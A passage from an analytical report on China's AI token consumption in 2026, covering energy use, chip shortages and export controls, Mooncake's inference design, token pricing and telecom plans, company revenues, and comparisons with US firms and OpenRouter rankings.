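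The next table turns these figures into average power, including the extra 42 percent for cooling and other equipment.

| Basis | Joules per token | 140 trillion a day | 500 trillion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, scaled to 30 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.2 GW | 0.8 GW |
| DeepSeek's service, February 2025 | 0.25 | 0.6 GW | 2.1 GW |
| Eight H20 chips, best result | 0.58 | 1.3 GW | 4.7 GW |
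| Simple assumption | 1 | 2.3 GW | 8.2 GW |
| Eight H20 chips, 64 short requests | 2.6 | 6.0 GW | 21 GW |

Other measurements show why the range is so wide. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested H100 and H200 chips and divided the energy of a request into a fixed part, mainly for reading the input, and an amount for each output token. A longer answer spreads the fixed part over more tokens, so energy per token can fall even though the whole request uses more. Mixture-of-experts models had a high fixed part when few people were using them, but batching removed much of that extra energy use.

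Larger models use more energy per token, but the increase is smaller than the increase in size. In *TokenPowerBench* (2025), the Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters used 7.3 times as much energy per token as the one with 1 billion. The paper describes energy as rising faster than the parameter count, which its own numbers contradict. Better serving software reduced energy per token by 25 to 40 percent.

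China's internet data services used more than 60 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026 up to mid-September, over 40 percent more than a year earlier, according to China Electricity Council figures reported by state television's finance channel. If the figures cover January to August, the average draw was about 10.3 gigawatts. At 0.25 to 0.58 joules per token, 140 trillion tokens a day would account for a plausible 6 to 13 percent of that draw. The comparison is rough, because data centres that belong to telecom operators, banks or government offices may be in other categories.

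The industry's average power draw rose by about 2.9 gigawatts in a year. An increase from 30 trillion to 500 trillion tokens a day would add 1.9 gigawatts at DeepSeek's rate and 4.5 gigawatts at the best H20 rate. So 500 trillion is consistent with the electricity figures only if services were very efficient or if much of the work took place in data centres outside this category.

China uses more than 10 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, and 1.3 gigawatts of continuous demand is about 0.1 percent of that. Demand from 140 trillion tokens a day therefore does not endanger the national supply, though a shortage of power on the local grid can still delay a particular data centre.

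### The shortage of computing power

On 16 November 2026 DeepSeek users reported new limits on its free app and website. Some could no longer continue long conversations after a few days of inactivity, and others used up their daily allowance in less than two hours. The app displayed messages attributing the limits to a lack of computing power, according to Yicai's *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026). The limits didn't apply to developers who pay by the token.

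DeepSeek didn't offer its users a paid subscription, and a free service can run short of chips no matter how many the country has. But its paying customers had trouble too. The company's status page recorded at least five partial outages and faults from October onwards, some of which affected developers, and on 15 October the service was down for five hours. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors in July that computing power was the team's real constraint.

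Training competes for the same chips, but a final training run can take little more computing than a day of China's token use. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to about 10 septillion (10^25) operations. By the 30-billion-parameter estimate, processing China's tokens takes about that many operations every 28 hours. Companies also run many experiments and failed attempts, and they have models generate huge numbers of practice answers during later training, but they rarely publish how much computing this takes.

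The shortage is therefore mostly of good chips in large, well-connected clusters. American export controls have made these hard to get since October 2022. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 to comply with the first rules, and the United States stopped their sale to China in October 2023.

Chinese companies could still get around the controls by renting advanced chips in data centres in other countries. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop this, according to the department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going into data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. Exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for American-owned customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim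 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule came too late to affect any of the 2026 token counts so far, and it didn't cause DeepSeek's limits, which began three days earlier. It could slow later growth, especially for companies that serve foreign users from rented data centres abroad. If the official count excludes tokens processed abroad, losing those data centres could raise it, because companies would have to move some of the processing to China.

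The same rule makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. Factories must presume that such chips fall under the controls unless the designer has American approval, and they now have fewer ways to show otherwise. As a result, Chinese designers will depend more on domestic factories.

China is producing more chips, but the public figures don't show how many are useful for AI. It produced 279.8 billion integrated circuits in the first half of 2026, 23.1 percent more than a year earlier, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. Most of these are ordinary chips for cars, phones and appliances. The computing capacity statistic is more relevant. Capacity rose by 710 EFLOPS between March and September, equal to about 720,000 H800 chips, but the statistic doesn't separate domestic chips from imported ones.

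Huawei is the best-known domestic supplier. It displayed its Atlas 950 system in July, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026). Huawei had announced the system a year earlier, describing it as 8,192 linked Ascend chips with a combined rating of 8 EFLOPS for 8-bit calculations. If each system ran at a fifth of its rated speed, 97 EFLOPS of useful computing would take about 60 of them.

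### How Mooncake gets more from the same chips

State television's finance channel reported the 500 trillion figure again on 17 November and presented software as a remedy for the shortage. Eastmoney's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿 AI算力紧张有新解法* (2026) carries the report, which is about Mooncake, the system that runs Moonshot's Kimi chatbot. Engineers at Moonshot and Tsinghua University built Mooncake to run the two stages of inference, reading the input and generating the answer, on separate chips. If the same chips do both, a long input can interrupt answers already in progress, and users see the text stop.

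Mooncake divides the machines into a group that reads and a group that writes. It also pools the servers' ordinary memory and disks into a shared store for keys and values. A request goes through four steps:

1. A scheduler picks one machine from each group, and the reading machine loads any stored keys and values that match the start of the input.
2. The reading machine processes the rest of the input, in pieces if it is long.
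3. While it works, it sends the new keys and values to the writing machine.
4. The writing machine adds the request to its batch and generates the answer.

Loading stored keys and values helps only if it is faster than computing them again. For an input of 8,192 tokens to Llama 3 70B, the keys and values take up about 2.7 gigabytes, and eight A800 chips can compute them in a little under half a second. The network must therefore deliver at least 6 gigabytes a second, or 19 if the chips are the faster H800s. Qin and colleagues found that a shared store could find up to 2.36 times as many reusable tokens as separate stores on each machine, and cut the computing time for reading input by up to 48 percent.

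Tests of the whole Mooncake system used 16 servers with eight A800 chips each and replayed the timing and length of real Kimi requests through a stand-in model. For ordinary conversations, Mooncake handled 59 percent more requests than vLLM, a widely used open-source program, when users could wait up to 300 milliseconds between tokens, and 498 percent more when the limit was 100 milliseconds. For requests from agents and tools, the gain was only 22 to 64 percent because those requests had shorter outputs and repeated more of their input, so vLLM handled them better. The results for agents matter for China's total because agents drove much of its growth.

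In daily use, Mooncake let Kimi handle 115 percent more requests on A800 chips and 107 percent more on H800 chips than its earlier system did. The television item gives older figures of 75 percent more requests and a more than fivefold gain with long texts. These match the first version of the paper *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024), where the larger gain, 525 percent, applied only to certain simulated cases.

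In the 2024 version, when there still aren't enough chips, Mooncake rejects a request at the start if no writing machine will be free to handle it, because reading a long input would then be wasted work. At first this caused swings in load. The scheduler accepted many requests while the writing machines were quiet, then turned new ones away once those machines filled up, until the reading machines were idle. The engineers reduced these swings by predicting how busy the writing machines would be when the reading finished.

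The industry has separated the stages for years, although television called Mooncake a new solution. *To Keep or Not to Keep* (2026) lists Mooncake alongside two other systems that do this, Splitwise and DistServe. Mooncake became open source in November 2024, and Alibaba and Ant adopted it, according to a presentation at the IETF, an internet standards body. Nvidia also used it in its serving software, Dynamo. Providers that already separate the stages can't double their capacity by doing so again, so Mooncake's gains are probably already part of the 140 trillion, at least at the larger companies.

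## What tokens cost and how much revenue they bring

At 1 yuan (about 15 US cents) per million tokens, China's 140 trillion tokens a day would bring in about 51 billion yuan a year. One yuan is a realistic price. In September 2026 DeepSeek charged that much for new input to its cheapest model, and the telecom operators' monthly plans cost between 0.6 and 2.7 yuan per million. But companies use most of the tokens in their own products or give them away, so sales in early 2026 were probably far below that rate.

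### How companies sell tokens

Developers usually buy tokens through an API, with separate prices for new input, cached input and output. Output costs the most because a model generates it one token at a time. Cached input costs the least because the provider has already done most of the processing.

The table shows September 2026 prices in US dollars per million tokens, from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* and Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026). The last column shows what the 50-step task from the discussion of agents would cost at these prices, with 108,000 tokens of new input, 2.84 million of cached input and 15,000 of output.

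| Model | Cached input | New input | Output | 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.60 | $0.03 |
| MiniMax-M3 | – | 0.30 | 1.20 | – |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | – | 0.40 | 2.00 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.022 | 0.66 | 1.98 | $0.16 |
| Meituan LongCat-2.0 | – | 0.75 | 2.95 | – |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3 | – | 1.40 | 4.40 | – |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 15.00 | $1.40 |
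| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.40 | 4.00 | 20.00 | $1.87 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 25.00 | $2.34 |

(The DeepSeek prices are off-peak. A dash means no figure.)

Prices vary widely among Chinese models. Kimi K3 costs about 40 times as much as V4.1-Flash for the same task, and its prices are much closer to the two American models' than to DeepSeek's. The models also differ in ability, so a cheap one that needs more steps can cost more than the table shows.

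With V4.1-Flash, new input costs 50 times as much as cached input. The 3-cent figure assumes that 96 percent of the input comes from the cache. At 80 percent, the rate in the logs from Alibaba's Bailian platform, the same task would cost 10 cents.

DeepSeek charges double at busy times, from 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. Beijing time, Monday to Friday. A company that runs its agents overnight pays half as much, and DeepSeek earns some income from chips that might otherwise be idle.

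Many companies also sell a small, fast version of their main model. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash costs a tenth as much as GLM-5.3, and Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Flash on the same day, according to 钛媒体's *智谱和MiniMax，进入“低价增长”时代*.

Subscribers instead pay a fixed monthly fee for a token allowance, and the provider keeps the money for any unused tokens. MiniMax sells a "Token Plan" of this kind. Basic chatbots are often free, and their owners pay for the tokens with revenue from advertising or cloud services, or with investors' money.

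### The telecom operators' plans

In May 2026, China's three big telecom operators began selling tokens like mobile data. Their Shanghai branches launched packages on 16 and 17 May, according to CGTN (2026), and customers can pay for some through their phone bills. The prices below come from CGTN, TechNode's *China's three telecom giants race into the AI token economy* (2026), Sixth Tone and Xinhua's *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026).

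| Plan | Price in yuan | Tokens | Yuan per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, smallest personal plan | 9.9 a month | 10 million | 0.99 |
| China Telecom, largest personal plan | 49.9 a month | 80 million | 0.62 |
| China Telecom, smallest professional plan | 39.9 a month | 15 million | 2.66 |
| China Telecom, largest professional plan | 299.9 a month | 150 million | 2.00 |
| China Unicom, Shanghai | 15 a month | 6 million | 2.50 |
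| China Mobile, Shanghai, with Tencent | 1 | 400,000 | 2.50 |
| China Mobile, Beijing | 24.99 a month | 10 million | 2.50 |
| China Mobile cloud phone with agent | about 60 a month | 50 million | at most 1.20 |

TelecomTV's *More than a token gesture?* gives 250 million tokens for China Telecom's largest professional plan, which would lower the plan's price to 1.20 yuan per million tokens. CGTN and TechNode give 150 million.

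The last row comes from a Beijing resident whom Xinhua interviewed in June. The resident uses a cloud phone, a phone system that runs in a data centre, with an AI agent that searches the news, compiles statistics and writes reports. Sixty yuan for 50 million tokens works out to 1.2 yuan per million. The tokens alone must cost less than that, because the payment also covers the agent. The figure also assumes that the resident uses the whole allowance, and using only half would double the price per token used.

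The resident said the allowance was ample. It would cover 50,000 short questions at 1,000 tokens each, but only about 17 of the 50-step agent tasks. The cheapest China Telecom plan would cover three such tasks a month.

Someone comfortable with an API could pay far less. The 50-step task costs about 0.23 yuan at DeepSeek's off-peak prices, but uses 2.9 yuan's worth of tokens on China Telecom's cheapest plan. The comparison assumes that the plan counts cached tokens in full, and the plan may offer a different model. Still, customers are paying for convenience as well as tokens. Industry insiders told Sixth Tone that the main buyers were government bodies and state-owned companies.

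### The price war of 2024 and the price changes of 2026

Token prices in China first fell sharply in May 2024. DeepSeek priced its V2 model at 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Nine days later ByteDance launched its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan for input and advertised it as 99.3 percent cheaper than the industry norm. Alibaba then cut the input price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free on the same day.

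List prices for the cheapest models have hardly fallen since 2024. V4.1-Flash costs 1 yuan for new input, the same as V2 did then, and 4 yuan for output, twice V2's price. Users save mainly because the same money now buys a much better model and cached input costs almost nothing.

By April 2026 Alibaba, Zhipu and Baidu had all raised their prices for models and cloud services, according to Gordon, who suggests they were under pressure to earn money from AI. Zhipu raised its API prices by 83 percent in the first quarter, 钛媒体 reports.

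DeepSeek's V4-Pro prices both rose and fell within five months. Apidog's *DeepSeek V4 API pricing* lists the launch prices from April. DeepSeek soon offered a 75 percent discount, then announced that it would keep the lower price after the promotion ended on 31 May. CodeGrit's *A discount that stayed* quotes the announcement. The reduced prices are from DeepSeek's website.

| V4-Pro, dollars per million tokens | New input | Output |
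|---|---|---|
| Launch, April 2026 | 1.74 | 3.48 |
| After the cut to a quarter | 0.435 | 0.87 |
| Early September, off-peak | 0.66 | 1.98 |
| Early September, peak | 1.32 | 3.96 |

By early September, the price cut to a quarter had ended, and output at peak times cost more than it had at launch. The price of cached input rose even faster, from 0.36 cents per million tokens to 2.2 cents off-peak and 4.4 cents at peak. The cost of the 50-step task rose from 7 cents to 16 cents off-peak, or 33 cents during working hours.

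Experts cited by Xinhua in June said the year's price cuts came from lower costs and would last. DeepSeek's price increase shows that this was too optimistic, though V4-Pro's off-peak prices were still well below its launch prices.

Prices can rise and fall in the same year because the cost of a token depends on the cost of running a chip and the number of tokens the chip produces. If a chip's rent rises 30 percent but better software doubles its output, each token costs 35 percent less. If the software stays the same, each token costs 30 percent more. A shortage of chips also lets a company with a popular model charge more than it needs to cover its costs, while competitors with spare capacity may cut their prices to use it.

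On 10 September DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash at lower prices than the previous Flash model and said it would move some V4-Pro requests to it. At off-peak rates, V4-Pro cost 3.3 times as much as V4.1-Flash for output and 4.4 times as much for new input, and it uses several times as many parameters for each token. DeepSeek seems to have been steering customers towards the model that needed fewer of its scarce chips.

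### What 140 trillion tokens a day would be worth

At 1 yuan per million tokens, 140 trillion tokens a day would bring in 140 million yuan a day, or 51.1 billion yuan a year. That is about 37 yuan a year for each person in China.

The result depends heavily on the price. The next table converts at 6.7 yuan to the dollar and treats the national total as if it were all one kind of use.

| Basis for the price | Yuan per million tokens | Billion yuan a year |
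|---|---|---|
| 50-step task on V4.1-Flash, 96% cached | 0.08 | 4 |
| 50-step task on V4.1-Flash, 80% cached | 0.24 | 12 |
| Simple assumption | 1.00 | 51 |
| China Mobile cloud phone plan | 1.20 | 61 |
| 50-step task on Kimi K3, 96% cached | 3.17 | 162 |

At 1 yuan per million tokens, the 500 trillion a day reported for June would be worth about 183 billion yuan a year. But the average price per token should be lower if the higher count includes more internal use or more cached tokens.

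Even 51 billion yuan is modest for this industry. Alibaba alone made capital investments of 123 billion yuan in 2025, according to Gordon.

Actual revenue is lower mainly because most tokens are not sold. ByteDance uses most of Doubao's tokens in its own products, where any income comes from advertising or subscriptions. Nationally, IDC's count of tokens sold through public clouds was about a tenth of the official total. If that share still held in March, about 14 trillion tokens were sold each day, worth about 5 billion yuan a year at 1 yuan per million tokens.

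Private installations bring in money too, but the customer pays for machines, software and support, however many tokens the system then processes.

### Revenue and margins at Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their accounts are public. The MiniMax column below comes from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The Zhipu figures come from 钛媒体, Bamboo Works' *Direct Drive does AI*, and Huxiu's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026), which compares the two companies.

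| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan | $116.6 million (about 780 million yuan) |
| Growth in a year | 400% | 283% |
| Revenue from API and platform services | 825 million yuan | $73.9 million (about 495 million yuan) |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | 2.13 billion yuan | $296.9 million (about 2 billion yuan) |
| Net loss | 2.07 billion yuan | $358.0 million (about 2.4 billion yuan) |

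Together, the two companies earned about 1.3 billion yuan from API and platform services in six months. At 1 yuan per million tokens, 140 trillion a day would have brought in about 25 billion yuan over the same period. The comparison overstates their share of the Chinese market, because MiniMax earned 60.8 percent of its revenue outside mainland China.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, such as computing power. Both companies therefore earned more from their services than they spent running them, but not nearly enough to pay for developing new models. MiniMax spent about two and a half times its revenue on research and development.

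Zhipu's overall margin fell from 50.0 percent a year earlier because the company used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own machines, which is more profitable than selling API services. The margin on the API business rose by about 25 percentage points to 24.6 percent, according to Bamboo Works, so that business was roughly breaking even a year earlier. Zhipu said its inference cost per token had fallen by 80 percent since the start of 2026.

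MiniMax's margin was up from 12.1 percent a year earlier, which the company credits to more efficient infrastructure. But Huxiu calculates that the margin was 33.7 percent in the second half of 2025, so it had fallen by almost half in six months.

Li Di, founder of the AI company Nextie, described selling API access as a return to the familiar cloud business in *透视大模型双雄中报* (魏, 2026). Serving one more user of an ordinary app costs almost nothing, but every extra token requires computing power and electricity, so growth in tokens raises costs along with revenue.

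Revenue was rising fast by the summer. Zhipu reported annualised revenue of about $1.6 billion for August, which is the month's revenue multiplied by 12. August revenue was therefore about 890 million yuan, more than its API business earned in the first half of the year. MiniMax reported annualised revenue of more than $800 million, but Huxiu says the company multiplied one week's revenue by 52, which can overstate annual revenue if that week was unusually good. Zhipu's management said its figure would exceed $2 billion by that method.

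These figures also show that 1 yuan is too low a price for some tokens. At that price, Zhipu would have had to sell 29 trillion tokens a day in August, three times IDC's figure for the whole public-cloud market at the end of 2025. It probably sold far fewer, at higher prices.

Annualised revenue could fall just as quickly. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that two customers each accounted for more than $250 million of Zhipu's annualised revenue, and together for at least 31 percent of it, according to 钛媒体. On the day DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash, Zhipu's shares fell by 10 percent and MiniMax's by 9 percent.

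### Whether lower prices caused the growth in tokens

The best evidence that usage doesn't depend simply on price comes from Zhipu, whose API calls grew by 400 percent in the first quarter of 2026 even though it raised API prices by 83 percent that quarter. Customers evidently wanted the newer GLM models enough to pay more for them, especially for programming and agents. Price may still have mattered, because calls might have grown even faster without the increase.

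Zhipu also reported that token calls on its platform rose more than 40-fold between the start of the year and 31 August, while its average API price rose about 101 percent. Revenue per token probably did not double along with the price. If it had, monthly revenue would have grown about 80-fold, and August's 890 million yuan would imply only 11 million in January. The API business already averaged about 27 million yuan a month in the second half of 2025, based on the revenue shares that 钛媒体 and 魏 report and the annual total in Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company* (2026).

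Zhipu's revenue per token therefore can't have doubled, and it probably stayed about level. The average price may leave out subscriptions, or cached tokens may have grown faster than the rest. The growth in volume is less surprising than it would be if customers had paid twice as much for each token.

Revenue per token clearly fell at MiniMax. 魏 reports that its chief executive, Yan Junjie, told investors that token use in July was 20 times January's. Monthly revenue rose only about fivefold, from an average of $14 million in the first quarter to about $67 million in August. That suggests revenue per token fell by roughly three-quarters, although the revenue total also includes income from apps. Token use grew rapidly as tokens became cheaper, but the growth also coincided with a new model, MiniMax-M3, and a general boom in agents.

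The national figures show no obvious effect of price. If CCID's 175 trillion is right, the daily count rose about as fast in the first quarter of 2026, when several companies were raising prices, as in the second, when DeepSeek and Tencent Cloud were cutting them. The 500 trillion figure is no more helpful, because it is probably based on a wider definition.

A price cut can also move tokens from one company to another without adding to the national total, so a company that doubles its volume after a cut may only have taken customers from a rival. 钛媒体 notes that Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud all offer interfaces compatible with OpenAI's, so a developer can switch by changing an access key and an address, then testing the new model.

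Low prices mattered more because they made agents affordable. Before the 2024 price war, Alibaba charged 20 yuan per million input tokens for Qwen-Long. At that price, the input for a 50-step task would have cost 59 yuan without caching, which few people would pay for a routine repair to a program. At 0.23 yuan, they can run the task several times and keep the best result. But models in 2024 could rarely complete such a task, so better models were probably the main reason for the growth, and cheap tokens allowed people to use them heavily.

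## How China's total compares with American companies and the OpenRouter rankings

People in China may well use more tokens than people in the United States, but no published figure shows it. No American agency appears to publish a national count. American companies report their own totals, which cover customers worldwide. Together, these totals probably came close to China's 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. The claim that China has overtaken the United States rests mainly on rankings from OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. The rankings show which models those developers choose, and few of the developers are in China.

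### What American companies report

At 140 trillion tokens a day, China would process about 4.2 quadrillion in a 30-day month. Google's monthly total was over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, or about 105 trillion a day, according to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026). This is the broadest of the American figures, covering everything from AI answers in Google Search to the models Google sells to developers. Two years earlier, Google's monthly total was 9.7 trillion. Google (2025) reported 980 trillion a month in July 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion in October.

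Google also reports how many tokens pass through its API, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, updates the figure every quarter. *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) put it at more than 16 billion tokens a minute, up from 10 billion a quarter earlier. *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) gave about 22 billion for July, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported nearly 32 billion by October.

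The available figures for OpenAI cover only its API, which handled 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*, and more than 15 billion at the end of March 2026, according to OpenAI (2026). In the same announcement, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users but gave no token count for them.

Microsoft (2025) reported over 500 trillion tokens for its fiscal year to June 2025, counting only Foundry, the platform where it sells models to developers. (SUFE gives the period as the first half of 2025, which would double the daily rate.)

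| Date | Company and scope | Published figure | Trillion tokens a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2025 | Microsoft, Foundry APIs | 500 trillion a year | 1.4 | Microsoft |
| July 2025 | Google, all products | 980 trillion a month | 32 | Google |
| October 2025 | Google, all products | 1.3 quadrillion a month | 43 | Google |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, API | 6 billion a minute | 8.6 | PYMNTS |
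| First quarter of 2026 | Google, API | 16 billion a minute | 23 | Pichai |
| End of March 2026 | OpenAI, API | 15 billion a minute | 22 | OpenAI |
| May 2026 | Google, all products | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 105 | Google |
| May 2026 | Google, API | 19 billion a minute | 27 | Google |
| July 2026 | Google, API | 22 billion a minute | 32 | Pichai |
| October 2026 | Google, API | 32 billion a minute | 46 | Rijo |

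These figures are easy to misread because they use different units. PYMNTS lists OpenAI's 6 billion tokens a minute alongside Google's 1.3 quadrillion a month. Google's daily figure is five times as large, but it covers all of Google's products, while OpenAI's covers only its API.

In mid-2025 Google alone processed 32 trillion tokens a day, about as many as the official count of 30 trillion for all of China. China's total then rose to 100 trillion a day at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion in March 2026. If Google's total grew at a steady rate between October and May, it was just under 60 trillion a day at the end of 2025 and about 80 trillion in March.

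Google's and ByteDance's totals are the closest match in scope, since both include the company's own products as well as outside customers. ByteDance's 120 trillion tokens a day in March was 50% more than Google's estimated 80 trillion. Some of that lead may come from generated video, which companies convert into tokens by different rules.

### Whether China uses more than the United States

A rough American total for March starts with Google's 80 trillion tokens a day and the 22 trillion a day from OpenAI's API. ChatGPT's tokens have to be estimated from message counts. OpenAI researchers counted about 18 billion messages a week from some 700 million users in July 2025. If 900 million users sent messages at the same rate, and each message took 5,500 tokens, the average in a ten-question conversation, ChatGPT would add 18 trillion tokens a day.

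That makes 120 trillion, excluding Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, xAI, Microsoft and any organisation that runs models on its own machines. Together, these would need to process only 20 trillion for the total to match China's 140 trillion. Programmers use Anthropic's models heavily for agents, so Anthropic alone might process much of that 20 trillion.

For June, the comparison depends on which Chinese figure is right. If Google and OpenAI kept growing at their earlier rates, their combined total, including ChatGPT, would have reached about 170 trillion tokens a day. That is almost the same as CCID's 175 trillion for China, and adding the American companies left out of the estimate would put the American side ahead. If the 500 trillion figure is right, China had nearly three times as many tokens, a lead the missing companies could not easily close. But that figure probably covers more than the March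 one.

The case for a Chinese lead is stronger when tokens are compared by where users live. Most of Google's and OpenAI's users are outside the United States, while China's official count is meant to cover domestic use. If American companies also processed 140 trillion tokens a day in March, and half came from users in the United States, American use would have been 70 trillion, half of China's total. Americans would still have used about twice as many tokens per person, roughly 205,000 a day compared with 100,000 in China.

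None of these margins is large enough to be reliable. It is unclear what China's count includes, and that alone could change the total by tens of trillions of tokens. The American companies don't explain their counting rules in any detail either.

The result is different for tokens sold to outside developers. IDC estimated that the public-cloud market in China handled 9.6 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025. Google's API handled 14.4 trillion a day worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, and OpenAI's handled 8.6 trillion a day worldwide in October. Together, that is more than twice IDC's total for China.

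Google Cloud also has more large customers than ByteDance's Volcano Engine. Pichai said nearly 500 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the year to July 2026. Volcano Engine had just over 200 customers of that size in June.

### What OpenRouter counts

A developer with an OpenRouter account can send requests to more than 400 models. OpenRouter forwards each request to a company that runs the chosen model, and publishes how many tokens each model handles. Chinese news outlets then add up these figures by the country of the company that made each model, so if a programmer in Berlin uses a DeepSeek model on a server in Texas, the tokens count as Chinese.

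In the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, Chinese models processed 165.94 trillion tokens and American models 13.94 trillion, according to Eastmoney's *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%* (2026). The claim that Chinese use was 11.9 times American use comes from these figures. OpenRouter's total traffic that week was 252 trillion tokens, which leaves 72 trillion unaccounted for.

The gap exists because the two national sums cover only the top nine models in the ranking, where the cut-off was 4.37 trillion tokens. The figures are consistent with seven of those models being Chinese and two American. American traffic spread over a dozen mid-sized models would hardly appear in the sums.

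Chinese models led on OpenRouter that week regardless of who made the models missing from the list. If American companies had made all of the missing models, the American total would have been 86 trillion tokens, so the Chinese lead was at least 1.9 to 1. The ratio of 11.9 to 1 applies only to the nine listed models.

The spring figures were much weaker. In the week of 30 March to 5 April, OpenRouter handled 27 trillion tokens, of which SUFE attributes 12.96 trillion to Chinese models and 3.03 trillion to American ones. Models below the cut-off presumably handled the other 11 trillion. If nearly all of those tokens went through American models, American models were ahead of Chinese ones.

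Accounts also differ on when Chinese models overtook American ones. Global Times' *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026) dates it to February, using monthly figures. SUFE dates it to early March and says that Chinese models had led for five weeks by 5 April. Eastmoney's count of 31 consecutive weeks to 29 November and Xinhua's count of 13 weeks to 26 July both imply that the run began on 27 April. So unless the outlets used different methods, American models were ahead again in the week before 27 April.

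Xinhua presented the ranking as China keeping first place in the world. But most of the world's AI traffic never passes through OpenRouter. Its rankings leave out people using ChatGPT, Gemini or Doubao, and companies that buy directly from a model's maker. The American models on the November list handled about 2 trillion tokens a day through OpenRouter, while Google's own API handled 46 trillion a day in October.

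OpenRouter's entire traffic is also small compared with China's total. In early April it was 3.9 trillion tokens a day, under 3 percent of China's March figure of 140 trillion. By late November it had grown more than ninefold, to 36 trillion a day, which was about a quarter of the March figure and 7 percent of the 500 trillion reported for June.

### Who uses Chinese models on OpenRouter

In December 2025, OpenRouter and the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published *State of AI*, a study of this traffic. It covers more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from the preceding year. The researchers used records of each request, which included the model, the number of tokens and the country where the account was billed. They also used a program to sort about 0.25 percent of the requests by subject.

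Accounts billed in the United States generated 47 percent of the tokens, and accounts billed in China generated 6 percent. Accounts billed in Singapore generated 9 percent, some of which may come from Chinese companies with offices there. About 83 percent of the tokens were in English and 5 percent in simplified Chinese.

Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run, averaged 13 percent of weekly traffic. Their share rose from about 1 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in their best weeks of 2025. If accounts in China generated 6 percent of the traffic in those weeks too, and used only Chinese models, accounts elsewhere would have generated about four-fifths of the Chinese models' tokens. The foreign share of those models' tokens was probably even higher in November 2026, when Chinese models had at least two-thirds of the traffic.

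American companies are among the main users of Chinese models on OpenRouter. SUFE reports that OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, said Chinese models were especially common in agent workflows run by US companies. A rise in Chinese models' share of OpenRouter can therefore reflect greater American use of AI.

Programming grew from 11 percent of all OpenRouter traffic to more than half. Chinese open models were used for a wider mix of tasks in 2025. About 39 percent of their tokens went to programming and other technical work, and a third went to role-play, in which the user and the model write a story as characters. SUFE argues that Chinese models do best at structured, repetitive work of moderate difficulty, where a skilled user writes precise instructions and checks the results. Agents divide many jobs into steps of that kind, and they use so many tokens that a model popular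 for agents rises quickly in the ranking.

### How easily the ranking moves

DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 processed 100 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, more than the other eight models on the list combined. OpenRouter's total rose by about 42 trillion that week, and Eastmoney's growth rates imply that this model's count rose by at least 34 trillion. The model had ranked first for six weeks. If the 1017 in its name means it was released on 17 October, it took first place in its first full week.

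Tencent's Hy4 flash rose almost as fast. It was released on 16 November, and by the following week it was second, with 26.6 trillion tokens. Developers can change models in a minute, so they will try a cheap new one and may leave it just as quickly.

The sums also change when models enter or leave the list because of its cut-off. The American sum fell by 27 percent that week, or about 5.3 trillion tokens. At least 3.4 trillion of that came from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a free Nvidia model that had been in ninth place and dropped off the list. Its tokens were no longer counted in the American sum, even if developers were using it as much as before. Zhipu's GLM 5.3 returned to the list in the same week and added 4.37 trillion tokens to the Chinese sum, although its use had grown by less than 1 trillion.

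SUFE names price as the main reason for the Chinese models' success, and compares $0.42 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V3.2 with $75 for Anthropic's Claude Opus. Anthropic had by then cut the price of its newest Opus models to $25, which reduced the difference from more than 170-fold to about 60-fold. But *State of AI* found that across the models on OpenRouter, a price 10 percent lower went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. That comparison can't isolate the effect of price, because expensive models are often better, but it suggests that a low price is not enough if developers don't want the model.

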